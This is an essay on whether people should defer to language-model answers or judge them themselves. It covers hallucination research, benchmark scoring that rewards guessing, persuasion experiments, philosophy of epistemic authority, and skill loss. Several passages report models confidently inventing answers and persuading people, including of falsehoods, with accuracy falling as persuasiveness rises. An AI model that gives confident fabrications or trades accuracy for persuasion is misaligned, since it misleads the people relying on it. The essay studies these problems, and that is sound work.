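# Whether human deliberation can remain in charge of what counts as knowledge when language models produce convincing answers

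## What it would mean for people to stay in charge

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People now ask chatbots factual questions that they might once have taken to a search engine, a reference book or a colleague, and the chatbots usually answer in finished prose, with the searching, choosing and summarizing already done. Philosophers disagree about whether people should still judge such answers for themselves, and psychologists have begun to measure whether they do.

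Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe an exchange of this kind in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it did not know or asked where the abbreviation came from.

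Suppose a reader has met the abbreviation in a document and receives just one of these answers. She can accept it, reject it, or suspend judgment, which is the state people report when they say "I don't know". How she arrives at her response is a separate matter. She may deliberate, alone or with others, which means weighing reasons for and against the claim before accepting it. For example, she may notice that the document is about biology and that an investment fund makes no sense in it. Or she may defer, which means accepting the claim because of who or what asserts it, without assessing the reasons herself.

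### Three senses of being in charge

The reader is in charge in the weakest sense if she makes the final decision to accept or reject the answer. Nothing in the exchange takes that decision away from her.

Examination requires more, because the reader's own assessment of the reasons must affect what she comes to believe. A rough test is to imagine the same answer with much worse support. If she would have believed it just as readily, her assessment did not affect her belief.

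The third sense is standard-setting, which applies mostly to groups. People are in charge in this sense when they decide which tests a claim must pass to count as knowledge, as a court does with its rules of evidence.

A person can keep the final say without examining anything. An office manager who can refuse any form but signs every one unread has the final say, yet the outcome depends only on what other people put in front of her. A reader who accepts every answer from a chatbot for a year is in the same position, and she may not notice, because she was always free to refuse. People can also keep setting standards when individuals no longer examine the claims themselves. Few patients have read the trials behind an approved drug, but people wrote the rule that the drug had to pass trials, and other people checked that it did. Kelly, who devised a procedure called the Epistemic Suite, speaks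 of keeping human deliberation in charge, and the final say alone would not meet that aim.

The distinction matters because knowledge is more than a belief that happens to be true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" for a stranger's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If the guess is right, a reader who accepts it holds a true belief, but few people would say that she knows the date. Philosophers usually also require a connection between the belief and the truth, such as good reasons or a reliable method, though they disagree about what that connection must be. Quattrociocchi and colleagues coined "epistemia" for plausible language replacing the work of checking whether a claim is warranted.

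People rarely defer to each other blindly. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) use two ideas from psychology to describe how deference normally works. Source monitoring is how people remember and evaluate where information came from, and epistemic vigilance is sensitivity to a speaker's competence, incentives and possible deceit. Gutoreva and colleagues worry that these habits weaken when a single interface does the searching, filtering and writing. Their position paper includes no experiment, but the worry applies easily to the PGGB case. A colleague who makes up an expansion of an abbreviation will often hesitate, and also has a track record, but the chatbot's reply gave the reader neither clue.

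### Why models answer when they could abstain

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation of why language models produce confident wrong answers. The paper, which has authors at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, traces these errors through the stages of a model's development.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so it learns to make few errors in them. A birthday mentioned only once follows no pattern, but the model has learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it still fills in a date.

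Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: producing a valid statement, and recognising one. Take a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Call the share it sorts wrongly err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The share of errors among the statements the model generates, err, then obeys

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

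where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the actual frequencies in the text. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates against two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is tiny. Pretraining itself pushes δ towards zero. What remains is that a model which cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. In a simplified setting they derive a number: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals, which appear over and over, give it little trouble.

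The result applies to models fresh from pretraining, but developers then train them further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Kalai and colleagues credit this stage, along with related methods, with reducing false answers, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. It also seems to make a model's confidence a less accurate guide to whether it is right. The probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were right fairly well before this kind of training, and less well afterwards. Also, a rater who does not know the right answer can judge only how the model's answer reads. This is an obvious gap in the method, though it is hard to say how much it matters.

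Scoring also rewards guessing. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know", which always earns zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little.

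OpenAI shows the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model two points ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71% to 61% and, judging by the published scores, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, though most readers would accept fewer right answers to avoid that many wrong ones.

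Their remedy is to have each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses L points, a right one gains 1 and an abstention scores 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1+L). With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. When told the penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

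The mathematics here is solid. Scoring is plausibly the main reason models still guess, though Kalai and colleagues did not measure this directly. Either way, people chose the rule that treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. They were in charge of the standard all along, and the one they chose works better for ranking models on a leaderboard than for helping someone who asks about an abbreviation.

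### Easy reading and the feeling of truth

Readers also tend to judge a statement true more often when it is easy to read. Psychologists call the ease of reading and understanding something "fluency". In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out well or poorly against the background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easy ones more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. The usual explanation is that familiar things are also easy to process, so people take ease as a sign that they have met the claim before and that it is probably right.

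Ease of reading may sometimes be a fair clue to a human writer's accuracy, since people who understand a subject often explain it more clearly. With a language model, the clue loses most of its value. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, point out that a model presents recollections, inferences and guesses in the same smooth prose, so a reader cannot tell from the writing which she is getting. Theirs is also a position paper, and the step from coloured letters to chatbots is their own inference. Work on political messages gives it some support. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, found that larger models write somewhat more persuasive messages, with sharply diminishing returns, and suggest that better coherence and consistency may explain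 the advantage. If so, nearly every current model already writes smoothly, and smoothness cannot explain why some persuade much better than others.

### When persuasion and accuracy come apart

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a much larger set of experiments to look for what does explain it. They had tens of thousands of British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards. The researchers then had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the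 conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

The average effect was 9.4 points. In the one experiment with a follow-up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. Among the instructions about how to argue, the most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. Across rhetorical strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

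Most of the claims were accurate: 81% scored above the midpoint of the accuracy scale. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. With the instruction to supply facts, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, against 78% with other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared different ways of training and directing the models:

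| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing, among candidate replies, the one predicted to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Further training on conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

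The last two rows matter as much as the first two. Models became more accurate without becoming more persuasive, and instructing a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive either. Large amounts of information, rather than falsehoods, seem to persuade people, and a model pushed to produce more information probably makes more mistakes.

This finding suggests that participants were responding to reasons, or at least to what looked like reasons, rather than simply deferring. But when told to supply facts, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Over nine minutes, that is about one every 22 seconds, which is faster than anyone can check them. Participants could judge whether each claim, if true, would support the conclusion, but they had to trust that it was true.

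These were political opinions, and the models were instructed to persuade and all dated from May 2025 or earlier, so the percentages should not be applied to factual questions people ask a current chatbot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* is closer to that case.

 

In one experiment from that 2026 paper, human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for true claims than for false ones, but language models did not. This may be because the models were more persuasive in general. Across the conversations with models, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their initial view, while false claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. A reader's prior knowledge seems to protect her, but it is little help with an abbreviation she has never seen.

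Doubts about the source protect people less than one might expect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversations corrected the misconception, and a warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the correction by only 28%. The warning should have had a larger effect if participants had been relying purely on the model's authority, although one short message may also be a weak warning. Models can also persuade people of falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports this result for models that were instructed to argue like confident experts and were free to invent evidence.

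Kalai and colleagues note that language models give false answers substantially less often than early ones did. This improvement changes the question about human judgment but doesn't settle it. Suppose a later chatbot gets PGGB right, and nearly everything else too. A reader who accepts all of its answers will hold mostly true beliefs. She can still reject any answer, but her own assessment of the reasons plays no part in what she believes. If the chatbot is reliable enough, it is fair to ask why her assessment should play a part.

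## The case for deferring to a more reliable source, and its critics

Long before chatbots existed, philosophers asked whether people should assess the claims of doctors and physicists for themselves. Some concluded that a sensible person often should not, and their case is stronger than it may sound.

### Why nobody can check everything

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins by listing things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one belief, but not for all of them. Some evidence might have stayed out of his reach however long he worked. For example, he believed that relativity physics is correct, but he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books that support it.

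Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose a cancer researcher knows from careful studies that laetrile, a supposed cure, does not work. A layman has seen none of the studies, but he has good reason to think the researcher did the necessary work. That gives him good reason to believe her conclusion, even though his reason concerns the researcher and not the drug. Hardwig denies that such a reason counts as evidence about the drug, but his main argument does not depend on this restriction. Worsnip notes in *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the debate, that recent work has dropped the restriction, since a reliable person's word is evidence in a perfectly good sense.

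Hardwig argued that only someone with an expert's training can tell whether a layman's objection is a good one, so the layman may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to him. Nor should he diagnose his own illness, even after reading up on it. But Hardwig thought a layman can reasonably refuse to defer if he has grounds to think that the expert is lying, biased or covering for colleagues, and that he should usually suspend judgment when experts disagree.

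Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 sightings of short-lived "charmed" particles. The equipment took about 50 person-years of work, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then analysed the data, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. Many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. If knowing a result requires having all the evidence for it, none of them knew this one. Hardwig thinks that either a person can know something "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the group knows it and no single member does.

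Hardwig's layman does not examine the claim himself, though he still has to form a view of the expert. Nobody can force him to believe her, but Hardwig holds that, outside those exceptions, he cannot rationally refuse, because she has the last word on the reasons. Such deference works only if somebody does examine the claim, and Hardwig insists that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. He also says that bias among scientists tends to come out because they can test their colleagues' arguments. It is less obvious where the chain ends when a chatbot answers. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, describes models as reliably passing on information that people had already justified. That description fits a fact that a model recalls from its training text, but not a birthday it guesses or a new proof it produces.

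### Replacing one's own reasons

A reader who defers may already have reasons of her own, and it is not obvious what she should do with them. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski gives a strict answer adapted from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. When a traffic officer signals a driver to stop, the driver should stop without weighing the signal against how empty the road looks, because the signal replaces that weighing. Zagzebski holds that belief on authority works similarly. She writes, in a passage quoted in Baril's review of the book, that an authority's belief is a reason "that replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". Philosophers call this the pre-emption thesis.

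The thesis applies only if a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach a belief that will survive her own later reflection by following the authority than by working the matter out herself. Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, as well as people, and most people would take a working thermometer's reading over their own guess at the temperature.

Her argument for the thesis starts from self-trust. People cannot check their own senses and memory without using them, so they have to trust them, and doubting them would put a person in conflict with herself. Other people's faculties are much like one's own, so consistency requires some trust in those too, and most of all in people who are better placed. Baril objects to the step from oneself to others. If the reason for self-trust is that it avoids inner conflict, that reason need not extend to anyone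 else, just as being offered a cupcake for trusting yourself gives you no reason to trust Joe, however similar his faculties are to yours. The objection seems right, and it would apply more strongly to a language model, given the seven differences between human and model judgment that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe.

A simpler argument, which Lange (2025) calls the track-record argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, does not depend on self-trust. If a source is reliably right more often than you are, you will hold more true beliefs by adopting its view than by mixing in your own.

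Suppose a reader has no initial leaning on a yes-or-no question. A source that is right 90% of the time answers yes, but her own reasoning, which is right two times in three, favours no. If her mistakes are independent of the source's, the source's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 for yes and her reasoning gives odds of 2 to 1 against. Together these make 4.5 to 1 for yes, or about 82%, so she should still answer yes. Her reasoning can lower her confidence, but it cannot change her answer unless it is more reliable than the source.

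A perfect reasoner would therefore lose nothing by keeping her own reasons and giving them their proper weight. Worsnip explains that defenders of full deference recommend dropping them anyway because people tend to be overconfident in their own judgment, so someone who intends to give it a little weight may give it too much. For such people, ignoring their own view could be more accurate even though it throws information away. This is a claim about how people behave, and it could be true of some readers and questions but not others.

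### Judging the source and understanding the answer

Advice to defer to reliable sources is useful only to someone who can find them. Worsnip presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If an expert is anyone publicly regarded as one, experts are easy to identify, but some will be misinformed or dishonest. If an expert is someone with a real record of being right, deferring is sound, but checking the record means learning the right answers some other way, and a person who can do that hardly needs the expert. Hardwig saw the problem too, and thought a layman could spot only the more obvious quacks and would otherwise have to ask other experts, which extends his dependence.

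Chatbots don't give some of the usual clues, such as hesitation. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots pose a new challenge. But models have one advantage, which is that testers can ask the same model thousands of questions with known answers. Nobody does this with a family doctor. A reader can then rely on the testers, much as Hardwig's layman relies on other physicians to recommend a cardiologist. However, an average score is a poor guide to whether a single answer is correct. A model that always gets capital cities right may still invent a person's birthday, so the reader has to notice which kind of question she has asked.

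Part of the evidence about any source is whether its claims make sense, and a reader who has set aside her own view of the claims cannot use that evidence. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes a version of this objection, which Worsnip considers perhaps her most forceful. She argues that a layman may surely refuse to believe an expert who says something obviously absurd, so his own reasons must still count for something. The reader who is told that "PGGB" in her biology paper is an investment fund is in this position. Worsnip thinks the objection is weaker against a broad consensus of experts, because true science can sound absurd. But a chatbot's answer is a single source, even when it reads like a summary of what everyone agrees on.

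Deference can also leave people with beliefs they do not understand. Hardwig imagines a leading physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He can confirm the physicist's credentials, but he has no idea what a quark is, and it seems odd to say that he now knows something about quarks. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that the pre-emption thesis has its worst results when a person and an authority already agree. Suppose a student has proved a theorem and her teacher confirms that it is true. If the thesis is taken literally, she should now base her belief on her teacher's word instead of her proof. She would be just as confident but would understand less well why the theorem holds.

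How much a person loses by deferring without understanding depends on the question. Nobody needs to understand why an abbreviation stands for what it does. A doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing what it rests on is worse off, because she may not see that a new symptom should change it. Moral questions are harder still, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone should defer on them. A chatbot will readily answer a factual question and a moral one in the same paragraph, but expertise on the first may not extend to the second. Worsnip gives the example of an epidemiologist, who knows how a virus spreads but has no special knowledge of how to weigh infections against disruption to a child's education.

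Several critics therefore reject a single rule. Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace them. Lange proposes a "total evidence" view for AI systems, on which the system's output is one reason among the user's others, though a weighty one. In practice the user defers to a system of proven reliability unless one of four conditions holds:

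- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to pre-emption than the name suggests. When none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and her own view of the claim has no effect. A lone user would also struggle to detect systematic bias, because it shows up only across many answers. The fourth condition is the most useful. A reader with the biology paper in front of her has context that a chatbot given only four letters lacks. If she pastes in the page and asks again, she loses most of that advantage, and she has more reason to defer to the second answer than to the first.

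Lange concedes that few current AI systems easily meet the standard for deference. The closest examples are narrow systems, such as medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

### Whether a language model can be an authority

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to treat a language model as one more source with a track record, as the argument so far has done. They hold that an authority on a subject must know or understand it better than a novice does. Knowledge requires beliefs, and they think language models have none.

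Rico Hauswald takes up this argument in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), which Mizrahi (2025) describes in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*. Hauswald observes that people using language models resemble novices consulting experts in several ways. For example, a user may have to choose between two models on a subject she does not know, just as a patient may have to choose between two doctors. If authorities must have beliefs, one could deny that models are authorities, grant that models have beliefs, or, as Hauswald does, revise the concept of authority so that beliefs are unnecessary. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs of what is true, strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. The outputs deserve this treatment to the extent that they are reliably connected with the truth.

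Mizrahi replies with two arguments. The first is that language models are "bullshit machines". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true, and Mizrahi argues that if a model's outputs fit this definition, they do not deserve the respect people give an authority. The second is that a model cannot take responsibility for what it produces or answer for it.

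The bullshit argument is the weaker of the two. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rightly trust its readings. Indifference to truth would matter if it made a model's outputs unreliable, but testers can measure reliability, and it varies greatly between models and between questions. Scoring rules that reward guessing give some support to Mizrahi's description, but developers can correct those rules, so they cannot show that no model could ever deserve deference.

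The argument from responsibility holds whatever the error rate. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, develop a similar idea from the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom. On this view, asserting something is an act that makes the speaker answerable for the claim. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions, nobody can hold it to account for the quality of its claims either. A doctor who gives a wrong diagnosis can lose her reputation or her licence, and her patients rely partly on that. A chatbot faces no such risk, although its developer may have a good deal to lose.

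In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Bell (2026) raises a different objection to Hauswald: if any reliable sign of the truth is an authority, then a tree's rings are an authority on its age, and authority means nothing more than reliability. Bell would keep the concept unchanged and reason about AI systems *as if* they were human witnesses, wherever the differences do not affect the question. Someone choosing between two systems could then ask, as she would about two experts, how often each has been right, whether others agree, and which interests or biases may have shaped the answers.

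Bell's proposal is sensible, but it depends on spotting the differences that matter. For example, two doctors who trained in different places and agree provide more evidence than one. Agreement between two models may add little if they learned from much the same text, and a user cannot see how much they share.

Some would not go even this far. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, and *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that model outputs fail the conditions for knowledge, partly because the models make no commitment to what they produce. Even if both are right, a reader could still be justified in believing a well-tested model, as she is in relying on tree rings to tell a tree's age, but there would be no one on the other side of the exchange who stands behind the claim.

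### When checking makes answers worse

The track-record argument compares a reader who works alone with one who defers. In practice, a reader usually reads the source's answer, accepts it if it looks right, and otherwise works out her own. Whether this is better than always deferring depends on how well she can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose the model is right with probability *m*. A reviewer rejects its wrong answers with probability *d* and, by mistake, its right answers with probability *f*. After a rejection she answers the question herself. She gets it right with probability *a* if the model was wrong, and with probability *b* if the model was right. Review gains something when she rejects a wrong answer and replaces it with a right one, which happens with probability (1−*m*)·*d*·*a*. It loses something when she rejects a right answer and replaces it with a wrong one, which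 happens with probability *m*·*f*·(1−*b*). Review therefore beats plain deference only if

(1−*m*)·*d*·*a* > *m*·*f*·(1−*b*)

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the wrong answers (*d* = 0.5) and rejects a tenth of the right ones (*f* = 0.1). She then answers 60% of the rejected questions correctly, whether the rejected answer was wrong or right (*a* = *b* = 0.6). The last column of the table shows her results when she instead looks up the rejected questions in a good reference work and gets 95% of them right.

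| Model's accuracy (plain deference) | With review, reviewer answers from memory | With review, reviewer looks the answer up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.762 | 0.839 |
| 0.90 | 0.894 | 0.943 |
| 0.99 | 0.953 | 0.990 |

Her review is well worth having when the model is right 70% of the time. The break-even point is about 88%, and at 90% her review does slight harm. At 99%, it raises the errors from one in a hundred to almost five, even though she is as careful as before. This happens because there are few wrong answers left to catch and many right ones she could reject by mistake. To do any good from memory at that level, she would have to reject fewer than one right answer in 130.

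A reviewer who rejects an answer can look things up instead of trusting her own memory, and doing so moves the break-even point to about 99%. What she does after rejecting an answer can therefore matter as much as how well she spots errors.

The formula also shows when the pre-emption thesis gives good advice. Suppose her rejections have nothing to do with whether the model is right, so that *d* equals *f* and *a* equals *b*. The change in accuracy is then *d*·(*a*−*m*), which is negative whenever the model is more accurate than she is. In that case her own reasons are useless as a check, and she should drop them. They become worth keeping once she rejects wrong answers sufficiently more often than right ones. Someone who approves everything, like the office manager who signs every form, has *d* = *f* = 0 and leaves accuracy unchanged. Shaw and Nave's experiments, discussed later, allow an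 estimate of a break-even point for real users.

Experiments on people working with AI fit this picture fairly well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to fall short of the better one when it was the AI, and to outperform it when it was the people. The experiments covered many kinds of tasks and ways of working together, so they are not a direct test of the formula.

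A later experiment shows how little people may gain from a model that outperforms them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians a set of difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 may have rejected its good suggestions, or they may have asked questions that did not elicit them.

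All of these systems are now old, so the sizes of the effects are out of date, but their direction is more likely to hold. As models improve, unaided reviewers will do harm on more tasks, unless they also improve or get better tools for checking.

### What a count of right answers leaves out

People have reasons to keep examining answers in some cases where the formula favours deference, and the best reasons concern mistakes that don't show up in an average. They would be right to stop in all such cases if accuracy on each separate answer were all that mattered.

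The formula treats every answer as a separate event, but many people may be relying on the same model. Suppose 101 people must settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If each is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. Now suppose they all defer to a model that is right 90% of the time. Each person becomes much more accurate, but the group's accuracy drops to 90%. When the model is wrong, the vote is unanimous, so no disagreement prompts anyone to check the answer.

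Real people's mistakes are never fully independent, so 98% is too generous. Worsnip also notes that philosophers disagree about whether a benefit to the group gives any individual a reason not to defer. An organization can avoid much of this dispute by asking only some of its members to examine answers. If the reviewer in the table checks one in twenty answers from the model that is right 90% of the time, about three more answers in 10,000 will be wrong, but the organization may notice a mistake that the model keeps making. The check works best if the reviewer writes down her own answer before she sees the model's. Anyone who asked all three chatbots about PGGB would have known that something was wrong because their answers disagreed, but comparing models doesn't reveal an error that they all share.

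Responsibility is another, more limited reason for people to examine a model's claims. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can ask the doctor why she believed it. "The system is usually right" is a fair answer on average, but it gives the patient nothing to dispute about his own case. If a model cannot answer for its claims, as both Mizrahi, and Sparrow and colleagues, argue, then a person has to, and she can do so properly only if she has looked at the reasons. This argument applies only where she is able to examine them. A doctor who must sign off on results she has neither the time nor the information to assess is there to take the blame. Sparrow and colleagues also warn that it would be unfair to hold people responsible for things they could not control.

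Finally, people who stop checking answers may lose the ability to check them. Worsnip describes a vicious cycle in which people defer because they cannot judge a question well, and so never learn to. Lange fears that specialists who defer to AI will lose their skills in the same way, but argues that his conditions for deference would keep them engaged. That seems optimistic, because a specialist who almost never finds a reason to override the system may stop looking for one.

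There is some direct evidence of skill loss. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

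Skill loss also distorts the comparison between review and deference. If the reviewer in the example starts catching only a fifth of the model's wrong answers instead of half, the break-even point falls from 88% to 75%. A hospital that measured only accuracy might then conclude, correctly, that its doctors should stop checking a system that is right 80% of the time, even though their checking would once have improved its accuracy.

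## The claim that language models imitate judgment

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, and several colleagues argue that a language model can agree with experts without exercising judgment, and that people who rely on it may stop judging for themselves. The case for deferring to a model rests on how often it is right, and they think this record can mislead.

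### Rating news outlets

The group's best-known experiment appears in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Meta's Llama (4 Maverick and 3.1 405B). The researchers compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites by fixed standards. NewsGuard considered slightly more than half of these outlets reliable.

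The models correctly identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets NewsGuard rated unreliable. They did worse on the reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini wrongly classified 32% of these as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models made this error most often with reliable outlets on the political right. Loru and colleagues think the likely cause is that extremist language and misinformation often appear together in the training text, and they do not take the pattern as a sign of political preference.

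Models also did nearly as well from an outlet's web address alone as from its homepage. Gemini's F1 score was 0.78 from the address and 0.86 from the homepage, and GPT's scores were 0.77 and 0.79 (F1 combines missed and mistaken identifications, and a perfect rater scores 1). So it is plausible that the models were recalling what their training text associated with an outlet instead of evaluating its content, although an editor asked about a famous newspaper would also answer from its reputation.

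In a second experiment, fifty Italian-speaking adults, none of them trained in assessing credibility, chose five of six criteria and ranked them. Each then browsed six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, scored the sites on the chosen criteria and said whether they were reliable. A program built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps and also wrote an assessment to go with each score. The comparison covered 27 sites.

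Both the people and the program ranked factual accuracy first. The program usually put ownership transparency, meaning whether a site says who owns and funds it, among its top three criteria. People rarely chose it and often ranked it last. They gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. Fact-checkers also look into who is behind a site, so on this point the program's criteria were closer to professional practice than the people's.

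The program flagged every unreliable site, but it also rejected 77% of the sites that people had called reliable. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

Loru and colleagues suggest that people probably ranked accuracy first because they had deliberated about it, whereas the program did so because of word associations. The experiment cannot show this, because participants gave rankings, scores and yes-or-no verdicts, which reveal little about how they reasoned. Some of their criteria also look like fluency. *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, Sapienza University of Rome's summary of the study, describes people's criteria as rhetorical, stylistic and emotional. If people judge that way, their judgment is not obviously better than what the program did.

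All seven models date from 2024 or the first months of 2025, and some were small, cheap versions even then. Google has since released Gemini 4 and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2, and current models can search the web and work through a problem before they answer. The agreement rates are therefore out of date. The group's main argument doesn't depend on them, because it is about how every language model works.

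### Seven differences

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, set out that argument. They begin with how a model writes. Its vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next,

P(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. They describe this as a random walk on a graph, which is a network of points (here, the tokens) joined by links that carry probabilities. They say that nothing in the procedure separates true continuations from false ones. A chatbot that invents an expansion of "PGGB" is doing exactly what it does when it gets an abbreviation right.

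They then divide human judgment into seven stages and claim that models differ from people at every one.

Grounding is about where judgment starts. People see and hear a situation and take part in it, while a model starts from text. For example, anyone in the room would hear the threat in "say that again and see what happens", but a model with only a transcript may read it as neutral. The comparison is a little unfair, because a person with only the transcript might miss the threat too. Images make a better test. In one described by UCLA Health, researchers showed leading models a few dots arranged like a human figure in motion, which even newborns recognise. Several models failed to identify a person, and one described a constellation of stars. Even the best models failed when the image was turned by 20 degrees.

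The next difference is in parsing. People perceive a scene as already made up of objects, people and intentions, while software mechanically splits a model's input into tokens, and a bad split can turn "therapist" into "the rapist". This seems the weakest of the seven differences, because splitting the text is only the first step, and the model's later layers relate each token to those around it.

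People also draw on experience. They remember particular events, understand from an early age how objects and other minds behave, and learn concepts through schooling and practice. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models have only statistical associations between words, and may therefore accept a physical impossibility if people often write about it. They cite models' failures on tests of intuitive physics, and on tests that young children can pass, which require tracking what someone else believes.

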